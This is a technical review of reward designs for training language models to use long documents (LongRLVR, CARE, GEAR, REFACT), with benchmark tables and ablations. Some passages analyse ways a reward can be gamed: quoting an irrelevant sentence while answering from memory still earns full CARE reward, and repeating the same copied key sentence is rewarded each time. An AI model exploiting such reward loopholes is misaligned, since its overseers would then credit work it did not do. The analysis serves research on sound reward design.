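They trained each of three models twice on these questions, once with the answer reward alone and once with the evidence reward added. RULER-QA is a synthetic test of questions that require several facts from a long context. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about realistic documents, and LongReason is a synthetic multiple-choice test.

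| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 62.77 | 30.4 | 49.31 |
| | Answer reward | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| | Answer and evidence | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.00 | 33.0 | 66.45 |
| | Answer reward | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| | Answer and evidence | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
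| | Answer reward | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| | Answer and evidence | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

The paper gives two LongBench v2 baselines for the 14B model: 40.2 before this training and 39.8 after training with the answer reward alone. On RULER-QA, the reported rise from 73.17 to 88.90 is measured from the model trained with the answer reward alone. The gain over the model before this training is 13.7 points.

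When the model was trained with the answer reward alone, the share of needed chunks it listed soon stopped rising, and so did its answer reward, which fits the theory. When the 7B model was trained with only the F-score as its reward, it learned to select chunks well. Its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first but later fell, presumably because nothing rewarded right answers.

The other ablations also used LongBench v2. The best value of $\eta$ was 0.1. Performance was worse at 0, where the evidence reward depended entirely on a right answer, and at 1, where it did not depend on the answer at all. A $\beta$ of 2 worked best, since lower values led the model to miss evidence and higher ones led it to select too much irrelevant text. Performance held up when the researchers divided the test documents into anything from 16 to 128 chunks.

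The choice of questions mattered about half as much as the evidence reward. With both rewards, the 7B model scored 38.6 when trained on the best-rated questions and 34.8 when trained on the worst-rated. Before the main runs, the researchers also removed questions each model could already answer well. Keeping them lowered the 7B model's score to 35.6, and removing the hard questions instead lowered it to 35.8.

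### Needed chunks often come together

The ceiling in Proposition 1 does not hold in general. Chen and colleagues state it for models in which selecting one chunk can change the chance of selecting another, but their proof assumes that the model is no more likely to select the rest of the evidence when it has selected chunk $j$. This assumption holds if selections are independent, but can fail otherwise.

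Suppose a question needs two chunks, and the model selects both with probability 0.1 and neither the rest of the time. The stated ceiling is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, but the true signal is 0.09, ten times higher. When a question needs every chunk in $G$, the signal is exactly

$$q\,(1-p_j)$$

where $q$ is the probability of selecting them all. This formula holds with or without independence, so the core of the argument survives. A model learns little from the answer reward if it almost never gathers the full set.

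But real models may gather all the evidence much more often than they would if they found each chunk independently. In the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, a model that has found Andrew Wood's name can use it to find the next piece of evidence. If a model finds the first of four chunks with probability 0.1 and each later one with probability 0.8 once it has the one before, it finds all four about 5% of the time. The signal for the first chunk is then 0.046, about 500 times the figure under independence. In the synthetic questions, finding one chunk probably also makes the others easier to find, since the evidence for each question comes from a group of similar chunks.

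The theory also gives every chunk its own score, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so learning to find evidence on easy questions can help it on hard ones.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that whether an answer-only reward teaches a model to reason step by step can depend on having easy questions in the training data. Their task lists the links of two chains in scrambled order and asks where the chain containing a given starting point ends. Their model is a simplified one-layer model with a slight initial preference for following links forwards. If enough training examples are easy, meaning that they start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one by one, in time that grows with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, the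 model's behavior barely changes even after a time that grows exponentially with the length.

They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles with linked variables. After training only on puzzles of the highest difficulty, 15, the model solved 52.9% of new puzzles at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, and still solved 91.6% when the mix stopped at 10.

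This raises a doubt about LongRLVR's answer-only baseline, because Chen and colleagues trained it without the questions the model could already answer. They report the effect of this filter only for training with the evidence reward. Keeping those questions might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

### When the model already knows the answer

Parametric knowledge also weakens the answer-only signal. Suppose a model can give the right answer from memory with probability $m$, whichever chunks it selects. Complete evidence then raises the average reward only from $m$ to 1, so the signal is multiplied by $1-m$. At $m = 0.9$, even a question that needs a single chunk gives a signal of 0.009 instead of 0.09. Making the evidence easier to find wouldn't help much, because the model can usually answer without it.

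The reward for correct chunks does not shrink in this way, but the model can still answer from memory. Under the reward table above, a remembered answer earns 1 of 2 possible points with no correct chunks, and both points if the right chunk numbers come before it.

Removing questions that a model already answers well probably excludes many whose answers it knows from memory. But the researchers gave the model the full document for this check, so the check can't distinguish answers the model remembered from answers it read. The training documents are also unaltered, so nothing in them is designed to contradict what the model knows. The higher scores are good evidence that the models find more of what they need, but they don't show that a model would follow a passage that contradicts what it remembers.

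### Listing chunks and reasoning from them

A list of chunk numbers is also a limited form of native retrieval, since the model points to the evidence without restating it. The model can still see the whole document when it answers, so it may ignore its own list. The reward scores the list and the answer, but not whether the answer depends on the list. Testing that would require changing the list and seeing whether the answer changes, as in the necessity criterion of Jia and colleagues. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Their run with only the F-score reward is indirect evidence of a connection between the list and the answer, since test scores rose at first even though the answers weren't rewarded.

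*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that dividing a document into fixed chunks can split up related information, and that having the model list chunk numbers separates retrieval from reasoning. In *LongR*, the model instead quotes the document as it reasons, much as in CARE. A small fixed model then measures how much easier each quotation is to predict with the question and document than without them. This needs no evidence labels, but an irrelevant sentence copied word for word would also become easier to predict. The reward is therefore better at detecting copied text than useful text.

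### Answer-only training that worked

Several experiments show that an answer-only reward can teach models to use long contexts. *LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five document question sets from 48.9 to 66.2 by training it on ordinary multi-hop questions and some retrieval and mathematics problems. Replacing half of the multi-hop questions with a harder kind called KeyChain brought the average to 72.4.

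A KeyChain problem hides the question in the document. The model starts from a 32-character code, finds the entry that gives the next code, and continues until it reaches the real question among decoys, so it can't answer from memory before then. Models trained on these problems began to plan, retrieve, reason and check what they had retrieved, even though they got no reward for finding evidence. The task needs a full chain of evidence, but each entry gives the exact code to look for next, so the selections are far from independent.

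Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, argue that varied training data can make special rewards unnecessary. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 problems in retrieval, combining evidence, and long-form reasoning, and kept only problems that a model solved in some but not all of four attempts. The models' average scores on seven tests rose by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points. In a shorter run, adding a judge's score for the reasoning lowered the average from 57.58 to 56.29, but the judge had no evidence labels, so this did not test LongRLVR's reward. Most of their answer rewards gave partial credit for each correct word, which makes rewards less rare.

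Partial credit can matter a great deal. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with LongRLVR, trained models to put up to eight missing paragraphs back in order. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a perfect answer is rare at first. Rewarding only perfect answers worked about as well as partial credit for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but much worse for Qwen2.5-7B-1M.

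These results don't contradict the theory, because in most of them the model had a reasonable chance of success from the start. But they do suggest that "requires" is too strong a word in LongRLVR's full title, *Long-Context Reinforcement Learning Requires Verifiable Context Rewards*. Still, the studies that directly compared answer-only training with and without an evidence reward agree that the reward helps.

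In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen (2026) ran one such comparison on 9,000 questions, a third of them from LongRLVR's data. Their evidence reward was the F1 score of the selected chunks. They removed questions for which one chunk supplied most of the answer, and this filtering should have favored an evidence reward. The table gives LongBench v2 scores.

| Study | Model | Answer reward | Answer and evidence |
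|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Gao and Marttinen | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 36.2 |

The evidence reward added 3.8 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B in one study and 1.0 in the other. The smaller gain may come from the smaller training set or the different balance of precision and recall. Gao and Marttinen also removed multi-hop questions that a test model always got right or always got wrong, and began training with easier ones, so their answer-only model probably had more successes to learn from.

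In their tests, the reward for correct chunks helped the model gather needed evidence, but the model also kept many distractors. Their own method lets the model add chunks to a working set, link them and drop them, and rewards each step by how much it helps a second model predict the right answer. A chunk that seemed useless when added can earn credit later, once the model finds the evidence that completes it. With this method, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 36.6 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 43.5.

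## CARE, a method that trains models to quote their context as they reason

LongRLVR's evidence reward needs labels showing which chunks each training question depends on. CARE, which Wang and colleagues presented in November 2025, uses evidence labels only in a short first stage of training. In the second stage, the model is rewarded for quoting its context as it reasons, and the only test of a quotation is whether its words occur in the context. This makes CARE easy to apply, but a useless quotation can receive the full reward.

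### Retrieving first and reasoning afterwards

Earlier methods also had models copy evidence out of a long context, but as a separate step before any reasoning. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, tested models on random passkeys placed in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Most of the models could find either half of a passkey at any length. Joining the two halves was easy in a short text, but the models failed more often as the text grew. The researchers therefore had the model write out the relevant facts first, then answer from that list.

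Prompting alone did not make Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, quote its context reliably. When it was asked to retrieve supporting facts for HotpotQA questions, 61.1% of the sentences it produced did not exactly match any text in the context, though some of these may have been harmless paraphrases. Fine-tuning the model on labelled facts followed by answers reduced this share to 0.29% and raised the share of labelled facts it retrieved from 34.1% to 68.8%.

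To check whether the retrieval step itself helped, Li and colleagues trained a second copy of Command-R on the same questions without it. That copy averaged 68.3% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 76.7% for ALR². The gap was widest in the longest contexts, of 128,000 tokens, where the second copy scored 57.4% and ALR² scored 75.2%. Neither had trained on contexts longer than 32,000 tokens. ALR² also did better on StrategyQA, which neither had trained on, scoring 71.5% against 59.7%.

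The result was less clear with harder distractors. *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* (Qiu, Embar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ICR², whose distractors are passages that search systems ranked highly for each question but that don't contain the answer. For example, one question asks where in California the giant redwoods are. The answer is Humboldt County, and one distractor mentions a business that closed in Redwood City.

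They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to copy the relevant passages between retrieval markers before answering. This version averaged 59 on LOFT, an easier test with randomly chosen distractors, compared with 53 for a version fine-tuned on answers alone. Both averaged 60 on ICR². A version that listed only the passages' ID numbers, much as LongRLVR does, averaged 55 on LOFT and 59 on ICR². Each task had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

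Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the model still needed the original context after copying passages from it. When they blocked its access to everything except the copied passages, its average on ICR² stayed at 60. The copied passages and whatever the model remembered were therefore enough. Memory may have contributed a good deal, because Mistral-7B had answered 49% of one set of the general-knowledge questions correctly without any context before this training.

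They improved the results further by using the model's attention to choose passages. Attention heads are components that determine how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. They found the heads that most reliably identified relevant passages, kept only the passages those heads selected, and ran the model on this shorter context. Combined with copying, this raised the averages to 68 on LOFT and 62 on ICR².

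*RecaLLM* (2026) observes that ALR² and similar methods largely treat retrieval as a step that a model can finish before reasoning. This can be a problem for multi-hop questions, because the model may not know what to look for until it has worked out an intermediate answer.

### Training models to search the web

Other researchers have combined retrieval with reasoning, but their models retrieved text from outside the prompt. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model received a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and another 0.5 for using the proper format, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, the reward was the F1 score of its answer, minus 2 points for a format error. The second stage used about 8,000 questions from two multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

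In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) left out the first stage. They trained on nearly 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set, and rewarded each answer by its F1 score. A completely wrong answer in the right format still earned 0.1. For testing, they discarded the documents that come with multi-hop questions and had the model search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead.

In both methods, the model writes a query, a program pauses the model and inserts the search results, and the model continues. Neither method trains the model to predict the inserted text, since the model didn't write it. In CARE, the model generates the quotations itself, so training has to teach it to choose what to copy and to copy it accurately.

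### Building traces that contain quotations

A CARE-trained model can quote at any point in its reasoning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question is which album featured the song that kept The Wanted's "Lightning" off the top of the UK chart. The model first quotes a sentence about "Lightning" debuting behind Rihanna's "We Found Love". It then looks for that song and quotes a second sentence, which places it on the album *Talk That Talk*.

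Wang and colleagues needed example traces to teach this pattern, and they illustrate the process with a question about a cinema ticket. In the passage, John's mother paid $15 to see a new superhero film. Regular screenings cost $10 to $12, and special releases cost $13 to $16. The question is whether she paid a reasonable price. A model that reasons without quoting might make up a usual range of $12 to $14 and conclude that she paid too much. In the desired trace, the model quotes the price and both ranges, treats the film as a special release, and concludes that the price was reasonable.

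The researchers made the examples from HotpotQA, which has labelled supporting facts. First, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through each question, with instructions to state what it needed to know before each step that drew on the context. They discarded the traces that ended in a wrong answer. This filter doesn't remove right answers that rest on memory or guesswork. In the cinema example, a first draft reaches the right conclusion from an invented range of $12 to $15 instead of the real prices.

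The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, the question, the trace and the supporting facts, and instructed it to insert every fact word for word, usually just before the conclusion that depends on it. They discarded any trace that was missing a fact, then enclosed the facts in retrieval markers like those of Qiu and colleagues. This left 7,739 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

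In the finished traces, each quotation comes before the conclusion it supports, but DeepSeek-V3 added the quotations after DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. A model trained on these traces can therefore learn where to put quotations without learning to depend on them.

### What the reward pays for

The second stage uses GRPO on questions that come with answers but no evidence labels. Each response earns

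$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{ret}}$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the token F1 of the answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct use of the reasoning and retrieval markers. The retrieval reward, $R_{\text{ret}}$, requires at least one marked quotation and requires all marked text to occur in the context.

Suppose the context is the unaltered Curie passage: "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891 to study." The table lists the rewards for four correctly formatted responses.

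| Quotation in the trace | Answer | Accuracy | Format | Retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw." | Warsaw | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | Warsaw | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "She moved to Paris in 1891 to study." | Warsaw, from memory | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw." | Paris | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

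The second response loses 0.2 because its quotation is invented, even though what the quotation says is true. The third quotes an irrelevant sentence and answers from memory, yet it scores the same as the first, because the check only tests whether the quoted words occur in the passage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a rather loose constraint". As they describe it, the check would accept even a single common word.

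The effect of the retrieval reward also depends on the other responses in the group. CARE samples five responses to each question. If all five give the right answer but one misquotes the passage, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. GRPO then strongly penalizes the response with the misquotation, giving it an advantage of −2.0 and each of the others +0.5. If one of those others instead gives a wrong answer and earns 0.3, the misquoting response's advantage is only −0.07.

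The retrieval reward therefore contributes the most to training when a model already answers a question reliably, which is when an answer-only reward contributes nothing. But if the third response in the table were in either group, it would have the same advantage as the first.

In practice, the accuracy reward probably discourages some irrelevant quotations. If a model can't answer from memory, finding the right sentence makes it more likely to earn the 0.7 for a right answer. DROP, the first dataset for this stage, helps because its questions ask for things like counts and comparisons within a short passage, which a model is unlikely to remember. Fine-tuning has also accustomed the model to quoting relevant facts. Training on altered passages would address the problem more directly. If "Kraków" were in the passage and were also the expected answer, the third response would earn only 0.3.

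### Moving from short passages to long ones

The second dataset, MS MARCO, has longer contexts and longer answers than DROP. Training starts with DROP alone and shifts gradually to MS MARCO. At step $t$ of $T$, the probability of drawing a question from DROP is

$$\alpha_t = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Training lasts 350 steps, so it draws equally from both datasets at step 175 and almost entirely from MS MARCO by the end. Wang and colleagues call this gradual change *curriculum learning*. It is meant to preserve the model's skill with short passages while the model learns to handle longer ones.

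The public materials differ on the second dataset. The paper lists MS MARCO, as does Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct CARE*, the page for one of the released models. The ready-made example in the released code, FoundationAgents' *CARE*, uses MuSiQue instead. This doesn't show that the published results came from training on MuSiQue. But MuSiQue is also one of the test sets, so anyone who runs the example unchanged would train the model on the same kind of question it is tested on, and could overestimate how well the method works.

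### Results on ordinary and rewritten passages

Wang and colleagues applied CARE to three open models and compared each with its original version. They also tested R1-Searcher, ReSearch and CRAG, a method that grades retrieved text and uses web search to improve it. The ordinary test sets were HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and MultiFieldQA, in which each question is about one long document. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where they reported none.

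| Base model | Method | Average, four ordinary sets | CofCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Original | 44.54 | 48.14 |
| | R1-Searcher | 47.67 | 45.25 |
| | CRAG | 32.99 | – |
| | CARE | 59.83 | 61.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.79 | 58.38 |
| | R1-Searcher | 49.17 | 43.61 |
| | ReSearch | 47.52 | 47.32 |
| | CRAG | 38.33 | 56.01 |
| | CARE | 56.81 | 64.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 51.64 | 64.40 |
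| | CRAG | 39.62 | 51.99 |
| | CARE | 61.63 | 67.75 |

CARE had the best average for all three models, mainly because of its gains on multi-hop questions. It gained 19.6 to 29.4 points over the original models on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 1.2 to 4.4 points on MultiFieldQA, where CRAG scored higher with the 14B model (50.89 against CARE's 48.81).

On CofCA, CARE improved LLaMA's score by 13.7 points, the smaller Qwen model's by 6.2 and the larger one's by 3.4. CARE added less to models that were better to begin with. This may not be a general pattern, since only three models were compared, but it is a reason not to expect a stronger model to gain as much as LLaMA did.

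Most CofCA questions concern invented facts, so a model has little memorized knowledge to override, although Wang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of passages that contradict such knowledge. The gains show that CARE-trained models read unfamiliar text better, but they are weaker evidence that these models would answer "Kraków" from a passage when they learned "Warsaw" in training. ConFiQA, whose passages contradict well-known facts, would have tested that more directly.

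### What each part of the training added

To find out which part of CARE was responsible for the results above, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method left out. The two middle runs of reinforcement learning used only DROP.

| Training | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | CofCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.64 | 58.47 | 46.96 | 30.78 | 58.38 |
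| Fine-tuning only | 42.24 | 47.08 | 61.51 | 33.82 | 59.21 |
| Fine-tuning, then DROP without the retrieval reward | 37.66 | 62.59 | 70.57 | 43.85 | 57.26 |
| Fine-tuning, then DROP with the retrieval reward | 38.33 | 64.10 | 70.69 | 47.49 | 60.60 |
| Full CARE, with DROP and MS MARCO | 48.11 | 63.45 | 70.11 | 45.57 | 64.56 |

Training without the retrieval reward raised the model's average on the three ordinary multi-hop sets from 45.4 to 59.0, but its score on CofCA fell slightly, from 58.38 to 57.26. The scores fit two explanations. One is that an answer-only reward lets a model improve on familiar subjects by drawing more on its memory, which doesn't help with invented facts. The other is that fine-tuning on HotpotQA and practice at short answers helped most on tests that resemble HotpotQA.

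The 1.1-point drop on CofCA is also small enough that it could easily be due to chance. If F1 varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 45 points, which is plausible when most answers are either fully right or fully wrong, each average over the set's 900 questions has a standard error of 45/√900, or 1.5 points. It is safer to conclude that training without the retrieval reward gave a large gain on ordinary multi-hop questions and none on CofCA.

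Adding the retrieval reward raised the CofCA score from 57.26 to 60.60. This is the paper's most direct evidence that rewarding quotations helps, because both runs used the same fine-tuned model and the same questions. But the gain is modest, and Wang and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so it is hard to say how much of it would replicate. On the four ordinary sets, the reward added between 0.1 and 3.6 points.

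The last step, from DROP alone to the full curriculum, added another 4.0 points on CofCA, more than the retrieval reward did, and raised the MultiFieldQA score from 38.33 to 48.11. Every version trained without MS MARCO did worse on MultiFieldQA than the untrained model, probably because HotpotQA and DROP mostly teach very short answers. The full curriculum did slightly worse than DROP alone on the three ordinary multi-hop sets.

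This comparison can't show that the gradual order helped, because the full version also used a second dataset, MS MARCO. Hugging Face lists 77,409 DROP questions, and CARE's training uses batches of 1,024. If the DROP-only runs also lasted 350 steps, the model saw each question between four and five times, so some of the benefit of adding MS MARCO may have come from new material. A run that mixed the two datasets in random order would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the data.

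The researchers also did not train a version on both datasets without the retrieval reward. They measured the reward's 3.3-point effect only with DROP, and the effect might be larger or smaller with the longer contexts of MS MARCO.

### How fair the comparisons are

The web-search models were at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher, and Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch, to find information outside the prompt, but Wang and colleagues tested them on questions whose answers were already in it. When a CofCA passage contains a rewritten fact, a web search can return only the real one or something irrelevant. The two models' low scores on CofCA show that searching the web is a poor response to these rewritten passages, but not that CARE is a better way to train a model to read than other methods designed for reading.

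On MuSiQue, with Qwen2.5 7B, the search models ReSearch and R1-Searcher scored 47.61 and 47.09, slightly above CARE's 45.57. ReSearch was trained on MuSiQue questions, so its advantage is not surprising. R1-Searcher's Qwen version also started from the base model, before any training to follow instructions, while CARE started from the instruction-tuned one.

ALR² and the method of Qiu and colleagues would have been closer competitors, since both retrieve from the supplied context. Wang and colleagues cite ALR² but didn't test either method. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much CARE gains from quoting during the reasoning rather than quoting everything first.

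The original models were also at a disadvantage because they answered in 6 to 25 tokens on average, which left almost no room to reason, while CARE wrote between 560 and 942. Some of CARE's gain over them must come simply from reasoning before answering. The original model with CARE's instructions, which tell it to reason first and quote the relevant text, would have been a useful baseline.

CARE generated roughly two to three times as many tokens as the search models, which generated about 275 to 315 per question but also had to read 2,000 to 2,800 tokens of search results. Whether CARE is cheaper overall depends on the price of searching and on how much more it costs to generate a token than to read one.

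All three base models date from 2024, and none was trained to write long reasoning traces. Many current models reason at length by default, so part of what CARE taught is now standard. The retrieval reward could still help a newer model, but the published gains don't show by how much.

Wang and colleagues measured evidence quality only on HotpotQA, because the other datasets lacked suitable labels. They compared the text each method retrieved with the labelled supporting facts, using BLEU and ROUGE-L, two scores based on shared word sequences. CARE scored highest for all three base models. This suggests that the models usually quoted relevant text rather than filling the markers with whatever would pass the check. But they had been fine-tuned on HotpotQA traces containing this kind of fact, so the result may not carry over to other documents.

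Overlap with labelled facts is also an imperfect measure of a good quotation. In one HotpotQA example, the model had to find the population of the city that contains the district of Yau Ma Tei North. It correctly identified the city as Hong Kong and quoted a 2021 estimate of 7,413,070. The labelled fact gives about 7.2 million, so a quotation with the newer figure would match it poorly, even though it answers the question. The same trace then quoted the district's own population, 12,817, which is irrelevant. The retrieval reward would treat both quotations alike if both were in the context.

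## Later experiments on rewarding quoted evidence

CARE rewards any quotation that occurs in the context and doesn't penalize quoting too much. This matters because current reasoning models already copy a lot from long inputs. Two papers from July 2026 proposed stricter rewards. One penalizes copying from the wrong parts of the text, and the other checks whether the quotations are enough to answer the question. Four other methods reward different signs that a model has used its evidence.

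### Copying long stretches of the input

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured copying with an *overlap rate*. They slide a window of $n$ tokens along the reasoning trace $y$ and count how often the same sequence occurs anywhere in the prompt $x$:

$$\text{Overlap}_n(y \,\|\, x) = \frac{\text{windows of } n \text{ tokens in } y \text{ that also occur in } x}{\text{all windows of } n \text{ tokens in } y}$$

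Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw" and the trace reads "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw so the answer is Warsaw". If each word counts as one token, the trace has eight three-token windows. Three of them occur in the prompt, so the overlap rate is 37.5%. Short windows pick up most shared wording, while ten-token windows mainly pick up longer copied passages.

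The researchers used GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem takes 10 to 20 calculations, and the facts needed to solve it are scattered among irrelevant numerical descriptions. The program that generates the problems also records which facts matter, so the researchers could tell whether a model had copied key evidence or distractors.

All seven models copied a good deal from the prompt, and they copied more as the input grew. With 8,000 tokens of input, the three-token overlap rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. With 64,000 tokens, Claude's rate rose to 29.7%, and Qwen-3.5-Plus's rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. Much of the copied text was in long passages. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also occurred in the prompt.

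Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. The table combines Fang and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems at seven levels of difficulty, with 64,000 tokens of input.

| Ten-token overlap rate | Problems | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55 |
| 20–40% | 721 | 64 |
| 40–60% | 105 | 11 |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0 |

The traces also grew longer, from about 21,000 tokens at low overlap rates to more than 58,000 at the highest. Accuracy was highest with a moderate amount of copying and collapsed above 40% overlap, though only 121 of the 1,050 traces were above that mark.

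This link does not prove that copying causes errors. A model that can't find a fact it needs may keep copying text as it searches, in which case the failure would cause the copying. Harder problems could also lead to both more copying and more errors. Fang and colleagues compared problems that take the same number of calculations, and accuracy still fell sharply above 40% overlap, whatever that number was. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because problems with the same number of calculations can differ in how hard the relevant facts are to find.

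For two of the Qwen models, most of the traces with very high overlap ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Copying used up the tokens in those cases, but the model may have started copying because it was already failing to find an answer.

The researchers also measured what the models copied, dividing the ten-token overlap with key evidence by the overlap with distractors. In six of the seven models, this ratio was typically higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the ratio was not very informative. Again, it is unclear whether copying key evidence helped the models answer correctly, since a model that has found the right facts will naturally repeat them.

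### Rewarding key evidence and penalizing distractors

Fang and colleagues turned this contrast into a reward called GEAR. It adds a bonus for overlap with the key evidence to the usual answer reward and subtracts a penalty for overlap with the distractors:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1 \times \text{Overlap}_3(y \,\|\, x^{\text{key}}) - 0.3 \times \text{Overlap}_3(y \,\|\, x^{\text{dist}})$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty excludes wording that appears in both the key evidence and the distractors.

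Because the penalty has three times the weight of the bonus, GEAR mainly discourages copying the wrong text. A trace with the right answer, 30% overlap with key evidence and 40% overlap with distractors earns 1 + 0.03 − 0.12 = 0.91, less than the 1 it would earn with the same answer and no copying. To earn more than 1, a trace must overlap with the key evidence more than three times as much as with the distractors.

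Computing the reward requires knowing where the key evidence is. Of the 3,200 training problems, 2,000 were GSM-Infinite problems or questions about PhantomWiki, a set of fictional encyclopedias. The programs that generated these problems record the evidence's location automatically. For the other 1,200, the researchers picked one to three short chunks of a real document and had a language model write a question that those chunks could answer. A model then had to reach the same answer from the chunks alone. This shows that the chunks are sufficient, but not that the rest of the document lacks the answer. If the document repeats a fact elsewhere, GEAR could penalize a model for quoting it from there.

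The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, using a method related to GRPO. The table gives average scores on four tests at 32,000 tokens and five at 128,000.

| Training | 9B, 32k | 9B, 128k | 35B-A3B, 32k | 35B-A3B, 128k | 27B, 32k | 27B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 65.6 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Answer reward | 78.5 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 75.3 |
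| Answer reward and key-evidence bonus | 73.4 | 61.9 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Full GEAR | 81.3 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 |

By itself, rewarding overlap with key evidence made every model worse than training on answers alone. Fang and colleagues argue that without a penalty, the model copies more from all parts of the context. Their measurements of the 35B-A3B model suggest that longer traces were the bigger problem. On RULER, a synthetic long-context test, the bonus barely changed the overlap rate, from 35.7% to 36.6%, but the average trace roughly doubled, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. Repetition may be part of the reason, because a model that copies the same key sentence five times is rewarded for every copy.

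The penalty on its own also lowered the 9B model's average at 32,000 tokens, to 72.0. When the bonus and the penalty had equal weights, the model averaged 78.4 or 78.6, almost the same as with the answer reward alone. Only the settings that weighted the penalty more heavily than the bonus brought a clear gain. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests they used for their main results, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

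With the full reward, the 35B-A3B model's overlap rate on RULER fell to 27.0% and its traces shortened to 2,066 tokens. This is better evidence than the original correlation that excessive copying hurts, because the researchers changed the model's behavior. It still isn't conclusive, since the same training may also have improved how the model searches.

One RULER problem asks for the three most common words in a long list of nonsense words. The untrained model copied the list until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. The model trained on answers alone got stuck repeating one word. The GEAR-trained model gave the right answer after 2,920 tokens, with an overlap rate of 0.6%. Its trace outlined a way of counting the words but hardly quoted the list, so a reader has little evidence to check the answer against. Native retrieval is partly meant to make the evidence visible, and a strong penalty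 on copying can leave less of it in the trace.

### Testing whether the quotations are enough

Jin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, kept explicit quotations but made the standard for them stricter. Their models mark each quotation in the trace, and it can be anything from a single name to several sentences. The reward has four parts:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{trace}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{ans}}$$

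The first two parts reward proper formatting and a correct answer. The *traceability* reward, $R_{\text{trace}}$, requires every quotation to come from the supporting facts labelled for that question. This is stricter than CARE's check, which accepts text from anywhere in the context. The *answerability* reward, $R_{\text{ans}}$, requires a second model, GPT-4o, to reach the correct answer from the question and quotations alone.

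In the unaltered Curie passage, a model could quote "She moved to Paris in 1891 to study" and then answer "Warsaw" from memory. CARE gives this response full marks. REFACT withholds the traceability reward, because the sentence is not a supporting fact, and should withhold the answerability reward too, leaving 0.6 out of 1. But GPT-4o has also memorized where Marie Curie was born, and if it answers from memory, the response earns 0.9. The answerability test therefore works best for facts that GPT-4o hasn't memorized.

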